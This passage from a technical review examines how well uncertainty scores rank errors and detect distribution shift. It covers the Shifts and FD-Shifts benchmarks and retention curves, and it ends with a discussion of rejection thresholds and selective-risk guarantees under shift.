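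The decomposition lets us check how much shift detection alone could achieve. The next table compares the published R-AUC of one baseline ensemble per task with calculated values for a random ranking and for a perfect shift detector that ranks at random within each set. For vehicle motion, the error is a corrected negative log-likelihood, which is high when the vehicle's actual path is very unlikely given the model's predicted paths.

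| Task | Random ranking | Perfect shift detector | Published ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.335 |
| Precipitation type | 0.214 | 0.187 | 0.164 |
| Translation | 36.4 | 35.5 | 34.57 |
| Vehicle motion | 32.6 | 29.6 | 10.57 |

All four ensembles did better than a perfect shift detector would have, so their scores must contain information about which predictions within a set are wrong. The gap is largest for vehicle motion, where a perfect shift detector would barely improve on a random ranking.

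#### Weather

The temperature baselines were decision-tree models that each predicted a temperature and a variance. A single model had an R-AUC of 2.320, and an ensemble of ten reduced it to 1.335. About a third of this improvement came from better accuracy, and the rest came from better ranking. The mean squared error fell from about 4.67 to 4.00, which lowered the area for a random ranking from 2.33 to 2.00.

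The single tree model's R-AUC was almost equal to the value for a random ranking, so its variance was nearly useless for ranking errors on the pooled data. By contrast, a single neural network had an R-AUC of 1.386, against 2.10 for a random ranking. The large benefit of ensembling therefore partly reflects how poor the single tree model's uncertainty estimates were.

Malinin and colleagues also compared several uncertainty scores from the same tree ensemble. Total variance is the variance between the models' predictions plus the noise they predict in the temperature. Other scores measure only the disagreement between the models, which is often called knowledge uncertainty because it tends to be high where training data are scarce.

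| Task and uncertainty score | Shift AUROC | F1-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, total variance | 0.660 | 52.4% |
| Temperature, disagreement between predicted distributions | 0.799 | 50.4% |
| Precipitation, one minus the top probability | 0.662 | 58.2% |
| Precipitation, best disagreement score for detecting shift | 0.837 | 56.9% |

F1-AUC is a fair comparison here because the scores for each task rank the same predictions. The disagreement scores were much better at detecting the shift but somewhat worse at detecting errors, probably because many forecasting errors come from noise. If ten models all give similar forecasts with high variance, total variance is high but disagreement is low.

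The loss in error detection is modest, though. Given the share of acceptable temperature forecasts estimated earlier, a random ranking would have an F1-AUC of about 43% to 46%, so the disagreement score still helps identify errors. The trade-off was also much smaller for an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement score had a shift AUROC of 0.677 and an F1-AUC of 53.6%, compared with 0.650 and 53.8% for total variance.

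For the neural networks' precipitation forecasts, the confidence score has a published shift AUROC of only 0.307, although it has the best F1-AUC of the scores compared. The score's sign was probably reversed in the AUROC calculation. Reversing it again gives 0.693, close to the 0.704 for entropy, a similar score.

#### Translation

In translation, the gains from ensembling were small and came almost entirely from better translations, as the previous section showed. The ensemble still detected the shift well, with an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.792 for single models.

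These results are compatible because the average error was 69.1 on news and 76.4 on Reddit, a small difference relative to the errors. Even a perfect shift detector would lower R-AUC by only about 0.9 from the value for a random ranking. Recognising slang and bad spelling therefore gives limited help in deciding which translations to hand over, at least when error is measured as low overlap with a human translation.

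#### Vehicle motion

Vehicle motion gave the opposite result, as the uncertainty scores ranked errors usefully but barely detected shift. Malinin and colleagues tested behavioural cloning and deep imitative models. In ensembles of five, behavioural cloning had the higher overall error (65.2 compared with 56.7) but the lower R-AUC (10.57 compared with 15.16). Random rankings would have given R-AUCs of 32.6 and 28.4 respectively, so the uncertainty scores reduced the area by about 68% for behavioural cloning and about 47% for deep imitative models.

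The AUROCs for detecting shift were 0.521 for behavioural cloning and 0.509 for the deep imitative models, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the behavioural-cloning ensemble's average error rose from 57.8 in Moscow to 95.0 on shifted data. Malinin and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty scores detect the shift poorly because all driving scenes contain much inherent uncertainty. A driver approaching a junction in Moscow may turn either way, so the model should be uncertain there too.

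### The 2021 challenge

A competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 used the *Shifts* data. Entrants received the evaluation inputs without the answers, and the organisers ranked entries by pooled R-AUC. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries took part in the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals continued to the evaluation phase. The translation track had no winner because no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

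*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the winning entry for temperature, an ensemble of 20 neural networks with an R-AUC of 1.141. The organisers' tree ensemble scored 1.335 and placed 55th of 73 submissions. The winner was much closer to the best model in the *Shifts* paper, a combination of tree and neural-network ensembles for which Malinin and colleagues report an R-AUC of 1.151.

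Bondarenko attributes the result partly to decision trees' difficulty extrapolating beyond their training data. The *Shifts* baselines support this. Tree and neural-network ensembles had almost the same root-mean-square error on in-domain data (1.52 and 1.51 degrees), but the neural networks had a lower error on shifted data (2.24 degrees, compared with 2.37 for the trees). On the development data, the winning ensemble's retention curve was below the baseline's at every retention fraction, including 1, so the ensemble was also more accurate overall.

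*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports the R-AUC and overall error of the top three vehicle motion entries. Alexei Postnikov won, and the model in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) came second. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) later improved on all three in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. The last column of the next table is R-AUC divided by the area for a random ranking, which is half the overall error.

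| Entry or model | Overall error | R-AUC | Share of random area remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 65.15 | 10.57 | 32% |
| Tseng and colleagues, third place | 61.86 | 8.64 | 28% |
| Pustynnikov and Eremeev, second place | 15.60 | 2.62 | 34% |
| Postnikov, first place | 15.68 | 2.57 | 33% |
| Wiederer and colleagues, 2023 | 11.95 | 2.21 | 37% |

The winner's R-AUC and overall error were both 76% lower than the baseline's, so almost all of the improvement came from better predictions. By the last column, the third-place entry had the best uncertainty ranking of the five. This comparison is only approximate, because the ideal area also depends on how the errors are distributed and is not available for these entries. Ranking did matter between the top two, since Postnikov had the lower R-AUC even though Pustynnikov and Eremeev had slightly lower overall error.

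The result also depended on the error measure. OATML announced that the organisers would use the average distance between predicted and actual positions, weighted by the model's confidence in each predicted path, but the final ranking used the likelihood-based error. Malinin and colleagues explain the problem with weighted distance using a T-junction where vehicles turn left or right. A model can minimise its expected distance by predicting a path straight ahead, which no vehicle will take. The likelihood-based error rewards a model for predicting both turns.

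Postnikov's winning model would have lost to the baseline, a behavioural-cloning ensemble, if the two had been compared by weighted distance. Wiederer and colleagues list an R-AUC of 0.455 for Postnikov's model on this measure and 0.258 for the ensemble.

Pustynnikov and Eremeev's plot shows that their model's uncertainty rises with its error. This is evidence that the model can detect its errors, but they conclude that it can detect out-of-distribution examples, meaning those unlike the training data. On the challenge leaderboard, as reported by Wiederer and colleagues, the model has a shift AUROC of 0.540, only a little above chance.

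### Separate scores for shifts and errors

*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) later trained the two kinds of *Shifts* motion model with an added loss that pushes their uncertainty to match their errors. Wiederer and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict an existing motion model's error. They paired it with a separate shift detector, which measures how unusual a scene's internal features are compared with those of the training data.

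They compared these scores with three others on the same predicted paths, so accuracy cannot explain the differences in R-AUC. The errors are weighted distances. The last column is the average of the in-domain and shifted areas, with a shifted share of 20%.

| Uncertainty score | Shift AUROC | In-domain R-AUC | Shifted R-AUC | Pooled R-AUC | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual features | 0.568 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
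| Path confidences | 0.546 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.440 | 0.442 |
| Gaussian process variance | 0.526 | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| Predicted error | 0.523 | 0.222 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| Likelihood of predicted paths | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.293 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

The best shift detector tied for the worst pooled R-AUC. A random ranking would have scored 0.536 and an ideal one 0.190. The unusual-features score achieved 28% of the possible improvement over random, and the predicted-error score 88%. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that a system should use separate scores for the two tasks. Their results support this for vehicle motion, although even their best shift detector was weak.

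The pooled areas are almost identical to the weighted averages, so the cross terms in the decomposition added almost nothing, as expected when the scores have similar distributions in both sets. Better shift detection would not have changed much. The average error was 1.03 metres on in-domain data and 1.23 metres on shifted data, so a perfect shift detector that ranked at random within each set would have lowered R-AUC only from 0.536 to 0.520.

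## Which uncertainty estimates still rank errors well after a shift?

Separate retention curves for in-domain and shifted data show whether an uncertainty score still identifies a model's mistakes in new conditions. In the benchmarks below, ranking usually gets worse after a shift, but falling accuracy often worsens the curve more than the poorer ranking does. No score is best under every shift. For image classifiers, one minus the probability of the predicted label, called the softmax score here, has been hard to beat despite being very simple.

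### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, built a benchmark called FD-Shifts from six image datasets. It has three kinds of shift:

- In a sub-class shift, the categories stay the same but their members change, as when a classifier that knows some breeds of ape meets others. The benchmark also puts tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras under this heading.
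- In a corruption shift, the images are damaged, for example by pixel noise. There are 15 types of damage at five intensities.
- In a new-class shift, some images show things that belong to none of the classifier's categories.

Jaeger and colleagues tested convolutional networks and a vision transformer already trained on a large image collection. They compared the softmax score with three groups of alternatives. The first group uses dropout, averaging the network's output over 50 runs with random parts switched off. The second requires extra training and includes ConfidNet, an added network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class, and DeepGamblers, the method with an option to abstain. The third comes from research on detecting unusual inputs.

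The softmax score, with or without dropout, was best or close to best on all in-domain data and under every kind of shift except new classes. This surprised Jaeger and colleagues, because the papers that introduced the other methods had claimed improvements over the softmax score.

Their accuracy and failure AUROC figures let us separate the two kinds of loss. The next table does this for the softmax score of the convolutional networks, using the formula that relates AUGRC to accuracy and failure AUROC. The "ranking unchanged" column gives the AUGRC the shifted data would have produced if accuracy had fallen but failure AUROC had not.

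| Data and shift | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AUGRC × 1000, in-domain | Shifted, ranking unchanged | Shifted, actual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 76.2 → 73.2 | 89.1 → 90.3 | 48.1 | 57.3 | 54.9 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 92.7 → 63.6 | 93.8 → 78.0 | 6.9 | 80.6 | 117.2 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospital | 94.0 → 73.9 | 89.2 → 71.2 | 7.9 | 54.9 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 94.3 → 72.8 | 93.7 → 86.5 | 5.0 | 49.5 | 63.7 |
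| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 75.1 → 47.4 | 87.4 → 80.8 | 54.6 | 169.8 | 186.2 |

Lower accuracy accounts for more than half of the increase in every row. In the four rows where AUROC fell, accuracy's share would be even larger if the calculation changed AUROC before accuracy. Ranking still got much worse on BREEDS and CAMELYON-17, but it improved slightly on the wildlife photographs.

Traub and colleagues later measured AUGRC directly on the same benchmark. Their figures are close to these estimates. The largest difference is on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (67.9 against 63.7), where the accuracy and AUROC are averages over very different levels of corruption.

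Dropout usually helped, but it did not always improve the ranking. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the AUGRC of the softmax score from 67.9 to 60.4. In Jaeger and colleagues' results, dropout raised accuracy on these images from 72.8% to 75.0% but barely changed failure AUROC (86.5% to 86.6%), so almost all of the benefit came from better predictions.

Rounding can also make the softmax score look worse than it is. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, which creates ties. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened to 82% of the transformer's predictions on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and failure AUROC was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers in their benchmark, but a comparison that uses 32-bit numbers could make a new method look good only because rounding lowered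 the baseline's result.

### A ranking of methods that reversed

The CAMELYON-17 results are the clearest evidence against choosing a method by its in-domain curve. The task is to recognise tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. The accuracy and AUROC in this table come from Jaeger and colleagues, and the AUGRC from Traub and colleagues.

| Uncertainty score | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AUGRC × 1000 |
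|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.0 → 73.9 | 89.2 → 71.2 | 8.13 → 91.3 |
| Softmax with dropout | 95.2 → 73.6 | 90.6 → 70.0 | 5.64 → 95.1 |
| ConfidNet | 94.0 → 73.9 | 95.6 → 73.6 | 4.36 → 86.1 |
| DeepGamblers, abstention score | 96.3 → 69.5 | 92.6 → 65.6 | 3.46 → 124 |
| DeepGamblers, softmax with dropout | 96.5 → 65.2 | 92.4 → 62.8 | 3.47 → 149 |

On familiar hospitals, the DeepGamblers abstention score had less than half the AUGRC of the plain softmax score, but at the new hospital its AUGRC was about a third higher than softmax's. By the formula, roughly three-fifths of that gap comes from lower accuracy and two-fifths from worse ranking. The split is approximate because the two studies used different settings for DeepGamblers on this dataset.

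Traub and colleagues tested two more scores from DeepGamblers models. These and the previous two had the four lowest areas under the curve of the 13 scores in-domain, but four of the five highest after the shift.

ConfidNet had the lowest AUGRC at the new hospital. It works on top of an existing classifier, so its accuracy is the same as for the softmax score, and its lower AUGRC comes entirely from better ranking. Its lead in failure AUROC shrank from 6.4 percentage points to 2.4. On the wildlife photographs, ConfidNet was the worst of the 13 scores both before and after the shift, so its success on tissue images is a weak reason to use it elsewhere.

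The ranking reversed even more sharply for the transformers. Jaeger and colleagues chose the learning rate for each version by its AURC on validation data that resembled the training data. On familiar hospitals, the dropout and plain versions both reached 99.6% accuracy, and the dropout version had a slightly better AURC. At the new hospital, the plain version had an accuracy of 83.4% and an AURC of 0.0625, while the dropout version had an accuracy of 60.5% and an AURC of 0.304.

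Results on CAMELYON-17 are unusually unstable, so Jaeger and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks per method on it. On other datasets, the in-domain ranking of methods was a better guide to their ranking after the shift. The DeepGamblers softmax score with dropout had the lowest AUGRC both before and after the shift on BREEDS and on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. An in-domain comparison may therefore pick the right method most of the time, but the in-domain curves can't be used to tell CAMELYON-17 apart from the datasets where it does.

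### Why unknown classes raise every score

When an image belongs to none of the classifier's categories, every label the classifier can give is wrong. If a test set contained only such images, the error-retention curve would be a straight line from 0 to 1 for any uncertainty score, because there would be no correct answers to separate from the errors. Evaluators therefore mix these images with familiar data.

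In FD-Shifts, the mixture contains all the images of unknown classes but only the familiar images that the classifier got right. Jaeger and colleagues leave out the other familiar images so that the result reflects only how well the score detects new classes. The accuracy after the shift therefore depends mainly on how many unknown images the evaluator adds. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy gets about 8,490 of the 9,000 familiar test images right. Its accuracy is 45.9% when these are mixed with 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, and 24.6% when they are mixed with 26,032 photographs of house numbers instead.

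This table compares the softmax score's measured AUGRC with the values for ideal and random rankings.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Share wrong (%) | Ideal AUGRC × 1000 | Measured | Random | Failure AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 1.6 | 4.93 | 28.5 | 93.7 |
| 10,000 from CIFAR-100 | 54.1 | 146 | 166 | 271 | 91.7 |
| 10,000 from TinyImageNet | 54.1 | 146 | 154 | 271 | 96.9 |
| 26,032 house numbers | 75.4 | 284 | 291 | 377 | 95.8 |

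The house numbers have by far the highest AUGRC, but the score detects them better than it detects CIFAR-100 images. Most of the 291 is unavoidable because so many answers in the test set are wrong. An area from a new-class shift can be compared with another from the same mixture, but not with one from a corruption or a new hospital.

Specialised detectors also do best on new classes. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training classes. The next table compares it with the softmax score on transformers of equal accuracy.

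| Test data | Failure AUROC, softmax (%) | Failure AUROC, Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, in-domain | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 78.2 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images added | 97.2 | 98.2 |
| House numbers with unseen digits added | 93.8 | 97.3 |

The distance was better at detecting unknown classes but much worse at finding mistakes on new varieties of known classes. Many of these varieties are easy to classify. A user who expects both kinds of shift would probably need both scores, as Wiederer and colleagues concluded for vehicle motion.

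### Ship power

*Shifts 2.0* reports separate results for a regression task, predicting the engine power of a cargo ship. Malinin and colleagues trained models on records with winds below 19 knots. The shifted evaluation data come from the last 18 months of the voyage records, with winds from 19 to 40 knots. The uncertainty score is total variance, and each ensemble has ten members.

The last column shows how far each ranking's R-AUC falls below the area under the random line, as a percentage of that area. The area under the random line is half the mean squared error.

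| Ensemble | Root-mean-square error (kW) | R-AUC (10⁵ kW²) | Random area removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational networks | 1,243 → 1,895 | 4.15 → 14.07 | 46% → 22% |
| Networks with dropout | 1,248 → 1,925 | 4.34 → 13.59 | 44% → 27% |
| Ordinary networks | 1,264 → 1,928 | 4.50 → 14.00 | 44% → 25% |
| Networks with built-in physics | 1,393 → 2,341 | 6.39 → 22.56 | 34% → 18% |

All four ensembles became less accurate and ranked their errors less well. If the variational networks, whose weights are probability distributions, had still removed 46% of the random area, their shifted R-AUC would have been 9.6 instead of 14.1. The variational networks were the most accurate after the shift, but the dropout ensemble had a slightly lower R-AUC because it ranked its errors better. That lead is too small to rely on, because the shifted R-AUCs of single dropout models varied by about 1.3 between training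 runs, more than twice the gap between the two ensembles.

The ranking is probably worse partly because the models' inputs don't include some of what changed. Malinin and colleagues mention water temperature, salinity and drifting sensors. A model calculates its variance from its inputs, so the variance cannot rise in response to a change that the inputs don't reflect.

Results on simulated data support this explanation. A physics formula generates the simulated power figures from the recorded inputs, so those inputs include everything important except the added noise. The ordinary ensemble removed 31% of the random area on in-domain simulated data and 59% on a set with unusual combinations of speed and weather. Some of that increase may arise because errors vary more in size in unusual conditions, so any informative ranking can improve more on a random one.

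### Voxels, lesions and patients

The other task in *Shifts 2.0* is to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in 3D brain scans. The model labels each voxel, a small cube of the scan, as lesion or healthy tissue. The retention curve depends on whether a "case" is a voxel, a lesion or a patient.

Malinin and colleagues rank the voxels in each scan by uncertainty, replace the most uncertain ones with the experts' labels, and recalculate how well the outline overlaps with the reference. They average the resulting curves over patients. They measure overlap with a Dice score adjusted for lesion volume, because ordinary Dice scores tend to be higher for patients with more lesion tissue. Higher overlap is better, so R-AUC is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at a perfect score.

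The training scans came from four hospital sites, and the shifted evaluation scans came from Lausanne.

| Model | Adjusted Dice (%) | R-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single | 67.6 → 55.8 | 2.77 → 9.87 |
| U-Net, ensemble of five | 68.9 → 57.5 | 1.76 → 7.40 |
| U-Net trained with dropout, single | 63.9 → 54.4 | 2.66 → 9.71 |
| The same, averaged over dropout runs | 61.8 → 50.1 | 2.52 → 7.89 |
| UNETR, single | 69.3 → 56.8 | 1.95 → 6.47 |
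| UNETR, ensemble of five | 71.4 → 59.5 | 0.63 → 2.88 |

U-Net is a convolutional network, and UNETR replaces part of it with a transformer. In Lausanne, the UNETR ensemble's overall error was about 5% lower than the U-Net ensemble's, but its R-AUC was 61% lower, so most of its R-AUC advantage must come from better ranking. The UNETR ensemble's R-AUC still rose more than fourfold after the shift, while its overall error rose by about 40%, so its ranking probably got worse too. Comparing R-AUC with overall error is rougher here than for ship power, because a Dice score is not an average of separate voxel errors.

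Averaging over dropout runs made the outlines worse but improved (lowered) R-AUC. Malinin and colleagues attribute the improvement to measuring disagreement between runs. However, they scored uncertainty by entropy for single models and by a disagreement measure for ensembles, so the table cannot show how much changing the score alone would have helped.

The size of the shift also reflects how they chose the sites. They left out one site at a time, trained on the others, and found that three of the five omitted sites were easier than the in-domain test data, so a change of hospital does not always make a task harder. They chose Ljubljana for the shifted development set because performance fell most there.

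Voxel curves need careful reading because lesions fill only about 0.1% of a scan on average. At a retention fraction of 0.99, an expert corrects 1% of the voxels, about ten times the average volume of lesion tissue. The useful part of the curve is therefore a narrow strip at its right-hand edge. All the models also beat a random ranking easily, because most of the scan is tissue where lesions of this kind cannot occur, and the models correctly predict no lesions there with low uncertainty.

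At the lesion level, each connected region that the model marks as a lesion is one case, with an uncertainty score calculated from its voxels, so an expert could reject a doubtful lesion as a whole. A lesion that the model missed has no predicted region to reject, so *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures* counts it as missed at every retention level. *Shifts 2.0* reports lesion detection without rejection, with F1 scores for the UNETR ensemble of 35.6% in-domain and 18.9% in Lausanne. It counts a lesion as found only if the overlap (shared volume divided by combined volume) exceeds one half.

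At the patient level, each scan is one case with a single error and a single uncertainty score, and a doctor takes over whole scans. This matches how hospitals refer patients, and the retinopathy benchmark of Band and colleagues (2021) draws its referral curves this way for shifts in country and disease severity. A model can have a good voxel curve but a poor patient curve. Suppose it mislabels 10 voxels in one scan and 1,000 in another, and gives the wrong voxels the highest uncertainty within each scan. Both voxel curves are ideal, but if the two scans have the same average uncertainty, a hospital that can review only one can't use that average to pick the scan with more errors.

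### Do newer results confirm the older rankings?

The re-run by Traub and colleagues supports the main finding of FD-Shifts. With AUGRC in place of AURC, no method consistently beat the softmax score across all the experiments, and dropout improved the softmax score in most of them. Traub and colleagues used the same experimental setup, so their result is evidence that the finding holds under a different measure, but not that it holds for newer models. Some methods' ranks did change with the measure. On the shifted wildlife photographs, with the training settings held fixed, the softmax score ranked fourth of 13 by AURC and second by AUGRC.

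Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why any classifier falls short of the ideal. At each retention fraction, they measure how much less accurate the retained predictions are than under an ideal ranking. This gap has five sources:

- noise in the correct answers, which no model can predict;
- a model too simple to learn the best available rule;
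- ranking error, where the score puts cases likely to be wrong ahead of cases likely to be right;
- chance variation in a finite test set;
- imperfect training and shifts in the data.

One study defines ranking error as the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong cases: the classifier's average chance of being right on the best possible selection of a given size, minus its average chance on the same number of cases selected by the uncertainty score. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, stretches or compresses a classifier's outputs. Such adjustments rarely change the order of the cases, so they can do little to reduce ranking error. In the study's experiments, only methods that used richer features of the input improved the order substantially, and shifted data required training designed to withstand the shift.

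The breakdown is more useful as a checklist of sources than as an exact measure of how much each contributes. The main theorem bounds the gap using the first four sources and assumes that all test cases come from one distribution. An additional fifth term accounts for shift. The term for an overly simple model can be large even when the model is perfect. For two classes, it compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the answer is class 1. If a model correctly predicts class 0 with 90% certainty, these chances are 0.9 and 0.1.

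These results broadly agree with the older ones. Combining several models or runs often helped in FD-Shifts and *Shifts 2.0*, and it can reorder cases in a way that rescaling cannot. These results do not show that the 2022 order of methods still holds. Jaeger and colleagues note that their convolutional networks were small and were not the best available at the time. Anyone choosing a method now should run a new comparison, with the softmax score as a baseline, rather than rely on the 2022 order.

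### Shapes that signal failure

Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes on 100 shifted cases. The table gives the selective risk for four rankings.

| Cases retained | Useful score | Uninformative score | Reversed score | Score with a confident group of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80 | 29% | 40% | 45% | 33% |
| 60 | 18% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 10% | 40% | 55% | 35% |
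| 20 | 5% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

A flat risk-coverage curve means the uncertainty score carries no information about errors. On an error-retention curve, such a score produces the straight line expected from random ranking, and a flat stretch is a good sign.

If selective risk rises as the system rejects more cases, the system is rejecting right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, which is worse than rejecting at random. An error-retention curve cannot rise as more cases are rejected, so a reversed uncertainty score appears there only as a curve above the random line.

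In the last column, rejecting the 40 most uncertain cases lowers the risk from 40% to 30%, but rejecting more raises it to 50% because many of the most certain predictions are wrong. Looking only at the first 40 rejections would hide this problem, which can occur when a shift creates a group of cases that the model confidently mistakes for familiar ones.

A rise at the far left of the curve may come from just one or two mistakes, so the evaluator should look at them. When Jaeger and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100 images from new sub-classes, the most confident "mistakes" were on pictures containing both fish and people. Either label was reasonable, but the benchmark accepted only one.

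## Does a rejection threshold chosen on familiar data hold after a shift?

A rejection threshold chosen on familiar data often does not hold after a shift, and a retention curve alone cannot show the failure. To keep the most certain 80% of a test set, an evaluator needs the score of every case in it. A deployed system sees cases one at a time and compares each score with a threshold its operator fixed in advance. The share of cases it accepts is its realised coverage, and the error rate among them is its realised risk. Either can be far from its planned value, even if the uncertainty score ranks the new cases as well as the old ones.

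### One curve, several outcomes

Suppose the ten predictions in the earlier example have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the system accepts any prediction with a score up to 0.55. It keeps five predictions, and one of them is wrong. If a shift adds 0.3 to every score, the order and the curve stay the same, but the system keeps only two predictions, both right.

| Change | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Realised risk | Error-retention curve |
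|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 20% | original |
| Every score rises by 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0% | same |
| Every score halves | 10 | 3 | 30% | same |
| Same scores, mistakes at 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 | 5 | 3 | 60% | higher |

When scores rise, the system can reject nearly every prediction. A rise of 0.5 would make it reject all ten, including the seven right ones. No mistakes would get through, but a person would have to handle all ten cases.

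In the last row, the shift does not change the scores. The system accepts five of the ten cases, as before, but its answers to three of those five are now wrong. An operator who only counts referrals would notice nothing unusual. To find the problem, the operator would need to check the system's answers against known correct answers for cases from the new conditions.

Metrics such as F1@95% or selective risk at 80% coverage retain a fixed fraction of each complete test set, which means choosing a new threshold for each one. An operator can sometimes do the same, because restoring the planned coverage requires only the scores of a batch of new cases, though restoring a target risk also requires their correct answers.

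### What guarantees on selective risk assume

Some methods choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user set a target risk, then search labelled calibration data for a threshold that meets it with as much coverage as possible. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted cases, $a$, and the mistakes among them, $k$, and solve

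$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{a}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{a-j}=\delta'$$

for $b$. If the true risk were higher than $b$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer mistakes would be below $\delta'$. A threshold passes if $b$ is below the target. The search tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds on $m$ calibration cases, so it divides the permitted chance of failure, $\delta$, equally among them.

With a target risk of 2% and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the threshold for a CIFAR-10 classifier kept 84.8% of about 5,000 calibration images and 84.7% of a similar number of test images. The risk on the kept test images was 1.5%. Test risk was below the target in all 38 combinations of dataset, network and target that Geifman and El-Yaniv report.

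The guarantee holds for an uncertainty score of any quality, although a poor score will reduce coverage. It requires the calibration cases and all later cases to be independent draws from one distribution. The experiments met this condition by design, because the calibration and test images came from the same collection. After a shift, the guarantee still applies to the old population but not to the new one.

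*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) bounds how much any shift can raise the chance that a case is both retained and wrong. The increase is at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. This bound is seldom reassuring, since a distance of 0.2 would allow a rate of 1% to rise to 21%. The error rate among retained cases could be higher still, because the bound is on errors as a share of all cases.

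Importance weighting gives a stronger guarantee, but under stricter conditions. Suppose 10% of calibration scans are noisy, compared with 50% at a new hospital. At a given threshold, the system accepts 80% of clear scans and gets 2% of those wrong. It accepts 40% of noisy scans and gets 15% of those wrong. Its risk is 2.7% on the calibration data and 6.3% at the new hospital, although its acceptance and error rates for each kind of scan are unchanged. Counting each noisy calibration scan five times and each clear one 0.56 times corrects the calibration estimate to 6.3%.

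*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) both use such weights. The method works for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error on any given input does not. Every kind of new case must also occur in the calibration data, and the weights must be known. Large weights may require a larger calibration set, and estimating the weights introduces errors that the basic guarantee does not cover.

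Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that a guarantee on risk alone can be worthless, because a system can meet it by rejecting almost everything. They therefore also require a minimum coverage, and their method certifies a threshold only if it can establish both. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no valid method can reliably certify every system that meets both requirements, however much data it has.

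Even with more structure, the method certifies a threshold far less often when it has to estimate the weights. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 with the true weights and in only 8 with estimated weights. None of the certified thresholds broke either requirement. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, it did not certify a threshold.

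Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive does not necessarily help either. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports 16 runs that applied a threshold from one dataset to another, with a target risk of 10%. Fixed and adaptive thresholds each missed the target in 14 runs. The runs that met it rejected all or nearly all cases. The adaptive method aims to control errors as a share of all cases, so if the system rejects half the cases, a 10% target allows a risk of about 20% among those it accepts.

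### Early evidence from question answering

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on mixtures of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets, and used the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% on the other datasets.

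Kamath and colleagues chose thresholds on the mixtures they were testing, so their main coverage figures are points on a curve. But they also break down the answered questions by source, so we can calculate how a single threshold affects each half of the mixture.

| Accuracy target on the mixture | SQuAD questions answered | Wrong among these | Other questions answered | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
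| 80% | 59% | 8% | 37% | 42% |
| 90% | 29% | 3% | 14% | 29% |

These figures are averages over the five datasets. The model answered fewer unfamiliar questions, as it should, but still far too many. A developer who had tested the first threshold only on SQuAD would have expected a risk of 8%, about a fifth of the actual risk on the other datasets.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right from the lengths of the passage and the answer and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one dataset that was not used in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.1%. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD reached 53.7%, so more than two-thirds of the gain required no shifted data.

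The gain also came almost entirely from familiar questions. By the same calculation, the system answered 76% of the SQuAD questions, up from 59%, while the share of other questions it answered stayed at about 37%, and 40% of its answers to those were still wrong. The calibrator made the system more useful on the mixture but did little to prevent wrong answers for a user who asks only unfamiliar questions.

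### Thresholds from the wrong calibration data

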